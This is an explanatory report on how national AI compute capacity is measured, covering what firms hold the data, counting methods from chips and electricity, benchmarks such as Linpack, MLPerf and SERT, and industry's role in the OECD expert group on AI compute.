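# Industry participation in national measurement of AI compute capacity

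## What national AI compute capacity means and who holds the figures

National AI compute capacity is the computing hardware and software available to a country for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments want to measure it, but they own little of the equipment. Private firms design, manufacture, install and rent out the chips, and they hold most of the records needed to calculate a national total. Companies take part in the measurement by supplying data, and some of their staff help lead the expert work that decides what to measure.

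The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reduced the subject to three questions in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023): how much AI compute a country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough to carry out the national AI strategy. The OECD concluded that no country then had enough data to answer them. An earlier article from its task force, *Measuring compute capacity*, attributed the neglect of the subject partly to its technical nature and partly to officials' mistaken assumption that a country can buy AI compute as easily as ordinary office IT. The work is still at an early stage, and the OECD's current *AI Compute* page describes its expert group's task as establishing a basic framework.

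Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others. An inventory would show how much compute capacity a country has. Comparing countries requires them all to compile their inventories by the same rules. Judging whether a country has enough capacity requires information about demand from users, many of whom don't track how much compute they use.

### What counts as AI compute

The OECD defines AI compute as "stacks of hardware and software used to support specialised AI workloads and applications", and requires that they do so efficiently. A stack is a set of layers that work together, namely processors, memory, storage, networking and the programs that run on them. National AI compute capacity is "the totality of resources that can be used to support AI development" and use, in pursuit of national policy goals. Both are working definitions. The second is loose because it does not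 mention borders or owners, and "can be used" does not specify who must be able to use the resources or on what terms.

Most AI computation goes into training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running large amounts of data through it many times. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One training run takes far more computation than one inference, but inference usually takes more in total over a system's life, because developers train a system a few times and users run it constantly. Training a large model requires a great many chips wired together, whereas some inference runs on a phone, so two countries with the same total compute could differ in their ability to train large models. The OECD cautions that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to a single machine with their combined speed.

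Most of this work runs on accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor works largely in sequence. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for video games. Others are custom designs such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Accelerators sit in servers, which are mounted in racks inside data centres, the buildings that provide power, cooling and network links.

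AI compute is harder to separate from general computing than the definition implies, because a data centre may run a weather model in the morning and an AI model in the afternoon. Google researchers estimated that machine learning accounted for under 15% of the company's energy use in 2019–21. A large cloud provider, which the OECD does not name, estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, and that about 40% of that money went on ordinary processors. Both estimates predate the boom in generative AI, and the AI share must be much higher now. Still, the second estimate shows that counting only accelerators can miss other hardware that does AI work.

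### One accelerator, from design to use

Several firms handle a GPU before it reaches a data centre. A chip company, most likely Nvidia, designs the circuit. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, cites estimates that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. Nvidia has no factory to make the chips, so it sends the design to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. TSMC or a specialist contractor then packages and tests the chip. A server maker mounts it in a machine with other accelerators, processors and memory, and ships the machine to a data centre.

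A cloud provider, a firm that rents out computing over the internet, may put the server in its own building. The server's owner may instead place it with a colocation operator, which supplies the building, electricity and cooling for customers' own machines. The final user may be a company training a model or a hospital running one.

Each party sees a different part of this chain. The table shows what a firm would normally know from its position, though some entries will vary with contracts and company practice.

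| Party | Quantity | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips ordered and sold, by model | The direct buyer's address, often a server maker's | Little, apart from what large customers disclose |
| Foundry | Chips made for each designer | Where it delivers them, seldom where they end up | Almost nothing |
| Server maker | Servers built, and accelerators in each | The delivery site, unless the buyer resells or moves the machines | Little |
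| Colocation operator | Power and space each customer takes, often without a count of chips | Exact | Electricity drawn over time |
| Cloud provider | Accelerators installed, by model | Exact | Who rents which machines and when, but only partly for what |
| User | What it rents or owns | The cloud region it picked, or its own site | The task itself |

Companies at the top of the supply chain can best see how many chips are made, while those at the bottom can best see how they are used. TSMC, a foundry, says in its annual report for 2025 that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility into the downstream use or user" of products that contain its chips. It adds that foundries may be unable to independently verify the performance features on which export controls depend. These statements come from a passage on legal risk, where a company has a strong reason to stress what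 it cannot see, but they are partly supported by a disclosure TSMC made in October 2024. It told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted entity.

Users know what they use compute for, but often little else about it. In a survey that the OECD expert group ran in 2022, 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute capacity, 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% did not measure it at all, and 20% did not know whether they did. The 118 complete responses came from people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, so the share that measures capacity is probably lower among organisations in general. A census of users would therefore be a poor way to measure a country's capacity.

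The cloud providers are therefore the best single source, and the largest have figures for several rows of the table. Google designs its TPUs, runs the data centres that hold them, trains its own models there and rents out the remaining capacity. Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators, which they have typically offered only through their own clouds. Such firms could use their internal records to report how many chips they have, where the chips are and much of what they are used for. Outsiders know far less about these chips than about Nvidia's, because their designers do not sell them on an open market.

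In 2023, the OECD found it hard to get validated data on AI compute in a market controlled by a few hardware, software and cloud companies, though in principle market concentration makes measurement easier because a statistical office would need to question only a few companies. Some holders of the data regarded figures on supply and demand as commercially sensitive.

### Whose capacity is it?

Even if firms handed over all their data, a statistical office would still have to decide which chips belong to its country. For example, a firm from country B might own a data centre in country A, fill it with accelerators designed by a company in country C, and rent them to users in country D. All four countries would have some claim to count the data centre.

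Academic work on "compute sovereignty", meaning a government's control over the computing its country depends on, offers a way to sort these claims. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, propose three levels of analysis, which amount to three tests:

- **Territory:** how much AI compute stands within the country's borders?
- **Owner's nationality:** which country do the companies that own the data centres come from?
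- **Chip vendor's nationality:** which country do the companies that supply the accelerators come from?

In the example, the capacity counts as A's by territory, B's by ownership and C's by vendor. None of it counts as D's, although D's users run models on the machines. It would count as D's under a fourth test, access, which the OECD's phrase about resources that "can be used" seems to allow. Access is the hardest of the four to count, because a cloud customer can move work between countries, and D's access lasts only as long as the contract and the goodwill of A, B and C.

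Countries' apparent AI compute capacity depends heavily on which test is used. Hawkins and colleagues applied theirs to nine public cloud providers with roughly 70% of the global market. They found AI accelerators in 33 countries, at 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres), and 24 of those countries had the equipment for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Ownership is concentrated in far fewer countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The vendor test barely distinguishes between countries, because one American designer, Nvidia, supplies most of the world's GPUs. China is a partial exception. Jackson and Hogg cite a 2025 estimate that gives Huawei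 28% of the accelerator market there, against 54% for Nvidia.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares the location of data centres with the nationality of their operators, using public reports on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, while operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the value. No operator could be identified for another 36%. Excluding that portion, the American share rises to about three quarters. The study uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity because most projects had not published their GPU numbers, although land, labour and bulk discounts all distort it. The broad result would still hold with a fair amount of error, so a country that counts every data centre on its territory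 as national capacity will often include machines run by American companies.

Operating a data centre is also different from owning it. Under colocation, one company may own the building, another the servers, and a third may sell the computing time. Unless a questionnaire specifies which owner's nationality to report, the answers will refer to different kinds of owner.

A government can claim jurisdiction over compute without controlling it. The host country can regulate what happens on its territory, and the operator's home country can regulate its own companies abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their firms to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues argue that which government prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. Chip counts don't measure these factors.

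The main danger for statistics is double counting. If country A counts accelerators by territory, B by ownership and D by access, the same accelerators appear in three national totals, and ranking the three countries would be meaningless. Hawkins and colleagues do not call any one test correct, because the relevant level depends on a government's aims. That seems right for a single country's planning, but anyone comparing countries has to use one test for all of them or publish the results of several side by side.

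### Installed, available and in use

"Capacity" can also refer to the accelerators installed in a country, those available to rent, or those in use. Suppose a country has 10,000 accelerators. One company keeps 6,000 in a private cluster for its own models, and a cloud provider offers the other 4,000 for rent. Installed capacity is 10,000, but a university or start-up can rent at most 4,000, and fewer if foreign customers have reserved some. If customers rent 3,000 of the cloud chips in a typical hour and the company keeps its own cluster busy, 9,000 are in use. Assuming that those 9,000 run at their rated speed would still overstate the computing done, because accelerators seldom reach it.

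The OECD distinguishes government-funded facilities, which typically serve academic or military users, from private clusters and from public clouds, which are open to any paying customer. Public clouds are the easiest to observe, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, because the other operators often publish nothing. The OECD's current method for mapping public clouds records which chip models a provider offers in each zone but not how many chips it has there, because providers do not disclose detailed capacity through their public interfaces.

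Cost keeps users from computing capacity that already exists. In the 2022 survey, 52% of respondents reported difficulty getting enough AI compute. When asked for the main barrier, 44% named cost and 13% named availability. A government that concluded from those answers that chips were scarce might build a data centre when a subsidy for researchers would have helped more.

Installed chips can also lack customers. Jackson and Hogg report that CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in renting out accelerators, has an agreement running to 2032 that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave fails to sell. The two firms evidently thought unsold capacity was likely enough to justify a contract. Such agreements can make sales figures misleading, because the capacity Nvidia buys would be recorded as sold whether or not anyone ran a model on it.

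### What governments want the figure for

The reason the OECD gives most often for measuring national compute capacity is to guide investment. A government deciding whether to buy a supercomputer, subsidise cloud time or leave matters to the market needs to know how much capacity its researchers and firms can already get, with separate figures for universities, small firms and large ones. It also needs some idea of what the capacity is for, since a few large machines for training advanced models serve a different policy from many small clusters for teaching.

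Energy planners need to know the installed electrical power of data centres by location, with a forecast of how much of that power the machines will draw. The grid has to supply every data centre in the country, whoever owns it and wherever its customers live. Environmental authorities want much the same information for water.

Ownership and supply matter more for security than total capacity does. A defence ministry may ask which foreign governments could reach the data or cut off the service, and how long existing machines would last if deliveries of new chips stopped. Regulators have the most demanding requirement. Richardson and colleagues take up an earlier proposal that data centre operators could keep records for governments, check AI companies' commitments about their compute use and help enforce rules. To use operators in this way, a regulator would have to know which customer is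 using which machines, and on what scale, and only the operator and the customer have that information.

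## Turning chips and electricity into a national figure

A government can calculate its country's AI compute from chips or from electricity. If it knows which accelerators the country has, it adds up their speeds. If it does not, it can estimate how many accelerators could run on the power that data centres have installed for computing equipment. Both calculations are simple, but it is difficult to get the inputs, most of which come from companies.

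### Counting from chips

The usual unit of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. Chip designers publish a maximum speed for each model. National capacity, C, is the number of chips of each model, n, times that model's rated speed, r, summed over all the models:

C = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃ + …

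*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) applied this sum to about 500 large AI machines from 2019 to 2025. The fastest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit calculations, so the total is just under 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which matches the study's figure.

The same calculation can be used to catch mistakes. A footnote in the study puts Summit, an American government supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, at 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or nearly 1.3 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That would make the V100 faster than the H100, released two generations later. The exponent should almost certainly be 18, which also fits the study's statement that Colossus is over 50 times as fast as Summit. A tenfold error in a national return would be easy to miss if the return gave only a total.

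Ratings are easy to find for chips on open sale, so the missing input is usually n, the number of chips. Sales estimates can provide a worldwide total, but they seldom show which country the chips ended up in.

### Estimating from electricity

Companies often announce a data centre's power while keeping quiet about its chips. The number of accelerators, N, is then

N = P × s ÷ p

P is the installed IT power, the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. The AI share, s, is the fraction of that power that goes to accelerators and the hardware around them. The power per accelerator, p, has to include the chip's share of the power used by its server and network, because processors, memory, switches and storage need electricity too.

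A reasonable value of p starts from the chip's thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most electricity it can draw for a sustained period. TDP is 700 watts for the version of the H100 in most large clusters. Pilz and colleagues multiply TDP by 2.03, a factor they derived from Nvidia's specifications for its own H100 server, to cover the other hardware. This gives about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip.

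Suppose that a country has 100 megawatts (MW) of installed IT power, that 40% of it serves AI, and that all the accelerators are H100-class chips at 1.4 kW each. These figures are assumed and do not describe a real country. The AI equipment can draw 40 MW, which is enough for about 28,600 chips. Their combined rating at 16-bit precision is about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The table varies the AI share and then applies an assumed utilisation of 35%.

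| AI share of IT power | H100-class chips | Rated speed (FLOP/s, 16-bit) | Speed at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14,300 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 40% | 28,600 | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 60% | 42,900 | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The AI share alone changes the national figure by a factor of three, and outsiders know less about it than about any other term in the formula. The share is close to 100% at a site built for AI, but finding it for all of a country's data centres requires asking the operators.

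Utilisation is the share of rated speed or available time that owners use. A figure of 35% could mean that chips run at half their rated speed for 70% of the day, or at about a third of their rated speed all day. Utilisation belongs in a separate column from capacity. Otherwise, a country with 14,300 chips that reports rated speed will appear to have almost as much capacity as one with 42,900 chips that reports the speed it achieved at 35% utilisation.

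Power figures also need labels showing whether they cover the whole building or only its IT equipment, and whether they are peak or average. A data centre uses electricity for cooling and power conversion as well as computing, and engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total power divided by its IT power. Pilz and colleagues cite American averages for 2023 of 1.43 for all data centres and 1.14 for specialised AI sites. If the 100 MW in the example were the power of the whole building, the IT power would be 70 MW at the first ratio and 88 MW at the second, and the count would fall from 28,600 chips to about 20,000 or 25,000. Metered consumption can instead make the count too low. Where Pilz and colleagues had both figures for a supercomputer, its peak power was on average 1.5 times its average draw during a benchmark run, so using average draw in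 the formula would undercount the chips by about a third.

The 1.4 kW figure for an H100 may or may not include cooling, depending on the source. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the total power of an AI data centre at roughly twice the TDP of its chips, which gives 1.4 kW per H100 with cooling included. With cooling included, Pilz and colleagues' method gives nearly 1.6 kW, using their estimated PUE of 1.10 for 2025. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the AI share.

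Running the formula in reverse for Colossus gives 200,000 × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.10, or about 313 MW, compared with roughly 300 MW in the study. This is weak confirmation of the method, because Pilz and colleagues calculated most of their power figures with the same formula. Their better evidence comes from the systems whose owners had reported power, where the reported and calculated values had a correlation of 0.97. A correlation that high shows that the formula puts machines in the right order of size, but it would be just as high if every estimate were 30% too large.

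The estimate also depends on the age of the chips. Computation per watt rose 34% a year among the leading machines in the study, almost entirely because of better chips. If a country's accelerators are two years older than the formula assumes, the estimate will be about 80% too high, even if the power and the AI share are right.

### H100-equivalents

Countries have a mixture of chips, and a total in FLOP/s has about twenty digits. Many analysts therefore convert the mixture into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a country with 10,000 H100s and 5,000 TPUv7s has about 21,500 H100-equivalents.

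H100-equivalents make sizes easier to grasp. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold or delivered. The 28,600 chips in the worked example are about 0.2% of that. But the conversion only divides every country's FLOP/s by the same number, so it cannot change the order of countries or correct any flaw in FLOP/s as a measure.

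### How the choice of rating changes a ranking

Numerical precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a chip uses for each number. With fewer bits, a chip can calculate faster and needs less memory, but it rounds more. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits. AI training moved from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s and has been moving to 8 since. The H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so if one country reports the capacity of 10,000 H100s at 8 bits and another reports that of 15,000 at 16 bits, the country with fewer chips will rank first.

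"Sparse" ratings can double the figure again. When a model's weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern, some chips can skip the multiplications by zero, and designers advertise the resulting higher speed. A dense rating assumes no such skipping. The H100's sparse rating is twice its dense one, and its sparse 8-bit rating is four times its dense 16-bit rating. By the sparse 8-bit rating, the 28,600 chips in the example would have 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI both use dense ratings. This is sensible because most models do not have zeros in the required pattern.

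Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit performance ratings, which are available for 92% of the systems in their analysis, because 8-bit ratings would have overstated the useful performance of machines from the early 2020s, when few developers trained at 8 bits. Epoch AI's sales database uses 8-bit ratings because major laboratories now train and run models at that precision. According to an Epoch AI newsletter, new number formats have taken three to four years to become widely used in the past, so the fastest rating on a new chip's data sheet may be for a format that few developers use yet.

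Epoch AI also points out that the choice of precision seldom changes the ratio between two AI chips' speeds, because peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. Total processing performance, which is speed multiplied by bit width, relies on this pattern to put chips on one scale. The important thing is that every country uses the same precision and states it.

Memory is a harder problem because no conversion of FLOP/s accounts for it. For each word a language model writes, the chip has to fetch a large part of the model's weights from memory. If memory is slow, the calculating circuits sit idle. Pilz and colleagues give the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China. It has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but matches it on some inference work because its memory is fast. A country with 70,000 H20s would have 10,000 H100-equivalents and rank below a country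 with 20,000 H100s, even though it would have more than three times as much capacity for that inference work.

Pilz and colleagues recommend comparing training capacity by FLOP/s and inference capacity by memory bandwidth, in bytes per second. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that compares chips by FLOP/s, memory and communication between chips. National totals will probably need at least two figures, because one cannot represent both training and inference.

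Networks and software also affect how much of a chip's rated speed is usable. A large training run has to pass results between thousands of chips, and a slow network leaves them idle. Pilz and colleagues still count poorly connected systems, reasoning that an owner can upgrade the network for about 10–20% of the system's cost. This is a fair measure of potential, but it overstates what the country could train today. They also cite the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which found AMD's MI300X less useful than Nvidia's H100 for large-scale training despite its higher rating. AMD's programming tools are less mature than Nvidia's, and the same may be true of the tools for Chinese chips.

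These are reasons for a statistical office to collect and keep the number of chips by model. With those counts, it can recalculate the total whenever the preferred numerical precision changes, whereas with only a total in FLOP/s it would have to ask the companies again.

### Linpack, MLPerf and SERT

A benchmark replaces the rating with a test. The three below measure different things, and none of them produces a national total.

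| Benchmark | What it runs | Who submits results | What it misses about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack (Top500 list) | A large set of linear equations at 64-bit precision | Supercomputer owners, voluntarily | Speed at low precision, and most company machines |
| MLPerf | The training and use of selected AI models | Mainly chip designers, server makers and cloud providers, voluntarily | Performance without special tuning, and machines that nobody enters |
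| SERT 2 | Small tests of processor, memory and storage at several loads, with a power meter attached | Server makers, for energy-efficiency programmes | The work of accelerators |

The Top500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers by their Linpack scores since 1993. Unlike a rating, a Linpack score comes from actually running the machine, including its network. But Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is a weakness when measuring AI capacity. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which has GPUs, with Japan's Fugaku, which has none. Their Linpack scores are close, at 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Eagle and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ for Fugaku, but Eagle's rating at 8-bit precision is nearly seven times Fugaku's. A country with two Fugakus would therefore score over 50% higher on Linpack than a country with one Eagle, but have less than a third of that country's capacity for 8-bit AI work.

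The list also has large gaps. A Linpack run takes engineers' time and machine time that a cloud provider could sell or use for training, and publishing the result gives competitors information. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. HPL-MxP, a lower-precision variant of Linpack, would suit AI better, but few owners have adopted it.

MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest to real AI work. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to bring a model to a set quality, and its inference tests measure how fast it runs finished models. Dell Technologies' *Running the MLPerf Inference v1.0 Benchmark on Dell EMC Systems* lists the six models in an early version, for image recognition, object detection, language, recommendations, speech and medical scans. Three had accuracy targets of 99% and 99.9%, which stop entrants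 from gaining speed by rounding numbers until the answers get worse. Later rounds added large language models.

Dell ran those tests on its own servers, as sellers do in much of MLPerf. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* complains that entrants in static benchmarks often submit software built for the test, which does not reflect real performance. SemiAnalysis does not name MLPerf and is promoting its own benchmark, but the incentive it describes is real. A more basic obstacle to a national figure is that MLPerf results are times and rates for particular models. One chip may be faster than another on speech but slower on language, so an office would have to decide how much each task counts before adding up the results.

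### SERT and accelerators

The Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT) measures how much work a server does for the electricity it uses. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of technology companies and other institutions, developed it. According to ENERGY STAR's *How to Measure Server Efficiency with SERT*, governments use the tool in the American ENERGY STAR label, the EU's ecodesign regulation for servers and Japan's Top Runner programme. The EU also relies on it for the server-capacity figure that data centre operators report.

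SPEC's *The SERT Suite Design Document* (2022) describes the procedure. SERT runs a series of small programs, called worklets, one at a time. For most of them, it first finds the server's maximum rate of work, then runs the server at fixed fractions of that rate while a meter records the power. Seven worklets test the central processor (CPU) with jobs such as compressing, encrypting and sorting data. Two more test memory and two test storage. In the overall efficiency score, the processor has a weight of 65%, memory 30% and storage 5%. For its rules on idle power, the European Commission (2020) uses the geometric mean of the seven processor results at full load (the seventh root of their product).

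None of these worklets uses an accelerator, so SERT results for servers with accelerator cards would not be representative, according to *Transitional Methods of Measurement for Servers and Data Storage Products* (2021), from Britain's Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. Testers remove the cards before testing. A commenter on the ENERGY STAR rules had asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for the same thing, arguing that the cards could distort the results.

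SERT 2 therefore does not capture accelerators. In the worked example, 28,600 H100-class chips at eight to a server would fill about 3,600 servers. A total based on SERT would count them as ordinary servers and leave out nearly all of their AI capacity.

SPEC's *SERT 2 Suite* announces that version 2.0.8, released in June 2024, supports Nvidia's Grace and AMD's MI300A. Grace is a CPU, and although the MI300A contains a GPU, SPEC announced no new worklet for it. The next version should add GPU tests. SPEC's *SERT 3 Suite* lists machine learning, language processing and GPU stress tests among its targets, though its latest notice, from September 2024, still describes the suite as under development.

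Another standard, *Energy Efficiency measurement methodology and metrics for heterogeneous servers* (2025) from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets out how to test servers with their accelerators in place. ETSI states that no efficiency standard for such servers existed before. The standard is meant for buyers choosing between similar servers. Efficiency scores cannot be added up into a national capacity figure, although the performance measurements behind them might help produce one.

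### Industry's part in setting the units

Companies have helped shape every unit described so far. The FLOP/s in a national total are the maximums that chip designers advertise, and an H100-equivalent is a designer's rating for its chip divided by Nvidia's rating for the H100. An office that adopts either unit therefore relies on vendors' figures even before it sends out a questionnaire.

SERT shows how far industry involvement can go. SPEC, the consortium behind the tool, says that "the industry" formed it in 1988. Engineers from competing firms designed SERT, with input from the government programmes that wanted to use it. Under SPEC's *Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT) Run and Reporting Rules* (2019), the platform's manufacturer defines the software settings that a valid test must use. If SERT does not support a processor, SPEC suggests that the tester ask the vendor to complete the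 acceptance process. SPEC's fair-use terms also forbid outside researchers from using SERT data in competitive comparisons if they generated the data for purposes other than official programmes.

Trade associations also took part. DIGITALEUROPE (2016), which represents technology companies in Europe, worked with SPEC's power committee and another industry group, The Green Grid, on a common position on how to reduce the test results to a single score. They analysed a large set of results from certified servers, which an outside critic would have struggled to assemble.

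None of this makes the tests unsound. SPEC decides by consensus, and a committee of rivals is a reasonable defence against a test that favours one of them. It is less help against omissions, because a test can be fair to every member and still leave out what a government needs to know. SERT's omission looks innocent, since SPEC released the first version in 2013, when few servers had accelerators, and neutral AI tests are hard to write. Tom's Hardware's *New server-focused SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarking suite* reports that the committee behind CPU 2026, a different SPEC benchmark, tried two AI programs and dropped both after finding that rewriting them in portable code made them behave unlike the originals. The article lists Intel, AMD, Arm, Nvidia and Dell among the firms on the committee.

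The newer work has company backing too. The ITU's 2025 counterpart to the ETSI standard, which has the same title, lists Huawei and Telecom Italia as its supporting members. David Kanter of MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, gave support and guidance to the OECD expert group on AI compute.

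## Industry experts as leaders of the measurement work

Company staff have also chaired official inquiries into how much compute countries have. A vice president of Nvidia led the OECD's work on the subject from its start, and a vice president of Google led a review for the British government. Both inquiries called for better measurement, and neither produced a full figure for national compute.

### The OECD task force

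The OECD takes outside advice on AI from a network of experts called ONE AI. In late 2020 the OECD added a task force on AI compute to bring together the main companies in the field and collect data, ideally in a way it could sustain.

In January 2021, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that Keith Strier, Nvidia's vice president for worldwide AI initiatives, led the new group. Strier had worked with dozens of governments during five years at the consulting firm Ernst & Young. The group was to have up to 30 members and was recruiting through talks with large hardware providers, including AMD, Intel, Microsoft and TSMC. Jack Clark, a former OpenAI policy director who co-founded Anthropic, was an early member. He compared compute to electricity and oil, saying governments could hardly make policy about them if nobody measured them.

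The OECD's staff wanted the experts' help. Karine Perset of its AI Policy Observatory told VentureBeat that some member countries were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". She said that if the group found a single measure, economists could compare a country's compute with its income per head or its inequality. The schedule was ambitious, with a first framework due by autumn 2021 and data collection to follow. Sharing information was voluntary for companies.

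In *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, Strier promised three products: a framework for measuring domestic capacity that officials without technical training could use, a tool for comparing countries, and a model for judging whether a country had enough capacity. He also described several ways to calculate a national figure. An analyst could add up the performance of every AI system in the country, although benchmarks measure performance under strict conditions that may not suit every machine. Counting machines by class would be less precise but easier for officials to understand. A composite index could combine the available figures into one score. Strier also suggested encouraging new kinds of submissions to MLPerf, a test meant for engineers, to produce data that governments could use.

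### Who took part and who decided

By the time the OECD published its blueprint in 2023, the task force had become the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate. Its three co-chairs were Strier of Nvidia, Clark of Anthropic, and Tamsin Heath of the British government's digital department. Earlier co-chairs included two other British officials and Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs a Japanese supercomputing centre.

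Industry was a minority in the wider group. The February 2023 membership list has 61 names, with 16 under business, 25 under national delegations and 12 under civil society and academia. The other eight were OECD staff or consultants. The business count slightly understates industry's presence, because two people in the academic category also worked for AI companies, MosaicML and Hugging Face. Those who gave input or reviewed the text included staff of Amazon Web Services, Intel, Microsoft, IBM and Lenovo.

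The group had no members from AMD, from Google, which designs TPUs, or from TSMC, the foundry that makes nearly all accelerators. AMD and TSMC had both featured in the 2021 recruitment talks. The OECD does not name the experts the group interviewed, so they may have included staff from these companies.

The co-chairs of such a group have limited power. Under terms of reference that the OECD (2024) wrote after the blueprint came out, the groups only advise, and their members work unpaid. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, selects the co-chairs in consultation with member countries and drafts the reports. The co-chairs help set the group's direction, moderate its meetings, decide whether to invite people nominated by governments and stakeholder bodies, and renew memberships each year. They aim for full agreement but can accept a majority.

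The blueprint followed the same division of labour. Celine Caira, an OECD analyst, led the drafting, with a contribution from Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. A committee of government delegates approved the text in December 2022. Strier and Clark could influence what the group discussed and whom it heard from, but governments made the final decision on what the OECD published.

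### Plans and results

Between April 2021 and April 2022 the group held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey. The table compares Strier's three products with what the OECD published.

| Planned in 2021 | Published in 2023 |
|---|---|
| A framework for measuring domestic capacity | A definition, questions for officials and possible indicators, but no procedure for calculating a total |
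| A tool for comparing countries | Charts of supercomputers by country, from the Top500 list |
| A model of sufficiency | Questions about demand and two sample country profiles |

The framework came closest to the plan. In it, the OECD asks governments to take stock of current supply and demand, estimate how both will change, and keep monitoring them. An annex lists possible indicators in eight groups: supercomputing clusters, the demands of AI systems, skills, private cloud providers, national AI plans, public spending, private spending and supply chains. The indicators vary widely in usefulness. For clusters, the OECD suggests recording processors, memory, power consumption, benchmark scores and utilisation, which would provide much of the data needed for a real inventory. A less useful indicator is the number of times national plans mention AI compute initiatives.

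The entry for private cloud providers is the weakest, considering how much equipment they own. The OECD proposes recording their market share and rental prices, but not how many accelerators they have installed, so a country could record both indicators and still not know the size of its largest stock of accelerators.

The blueprint gives no country totals for AI compute. The closest it comes is a pair of Top500 charts, which the OECD calls a preliminary proxy. In November 2022, China ranked first by number of listed supercomputers, with 32% to the United States' 25%. It ranked third by combined speed, with 11%, behind the United States with 44% and Japan with 13%. But these speeds are Linpack scores, which are a poor guide to AI capacity.

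The blueprint has no formula or threshold for judging whether a country has enough compute. One of its sample profiles describes an emerging economy with good telecommunications, few data centres and little scientific education, and suggests that the government explore using compute abroad and forming partnerships to build infrastructure and train workers. This advice is reasonable, but it does not help a minister choose between 1,000 and 10,000 accelerators.

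The framework also arrived more than a year late. A volunteer group that met eight times in a year could agree on what to count, but a census of data centres needs full-time staff and either legal powers to collect the data or companies willing to share it. The OECD later avoided part of this problem by counting public cloud regions from published listings.

### The survey and the unnamed cloud provider

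Only 78 of the survey's 118 respondents answered the question about measuring AI compute capacity. Of those, about 21 (27%) measured it and about 24 (31%) did not.

The respondents also did not represent users worldwide well. Latin America, including Mexico, supplied 26% of them, the United States 24% and Asia only 5%, although Asia has several of the largest computing economies. Nearly two thirds worked for organisations with more than 250 people. The result shows that many informed users keep no regular count, which is useful to know before designing a questionnaire, but it is too weak to compare countries or industries. Spending data would not have made up for the missing counts either, since 37% of those who answered a question about costs did not know what share of their organisation's budget went on AI compute.

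The blueprint includes figures from the large cloud provider mentioned earlier, which refused to be named because of concerns about commercial confidentiality. The company estimated for the OECD that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, including 3–4.5% of those budgets on training and 4–4.5% on inference. The training and inference ranges add up to 7–9%, so either the company rounded them or some of the spending fell outside both categories.

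An outsider could not have worked out this division between training and inference from chip sales, because the same accelerators can do both. The provider could estimate it because it deals with the customers. Its estimate that these customers spent at least as much on inference as on training was valuable for a government considering whether to plan only for large training clusters.

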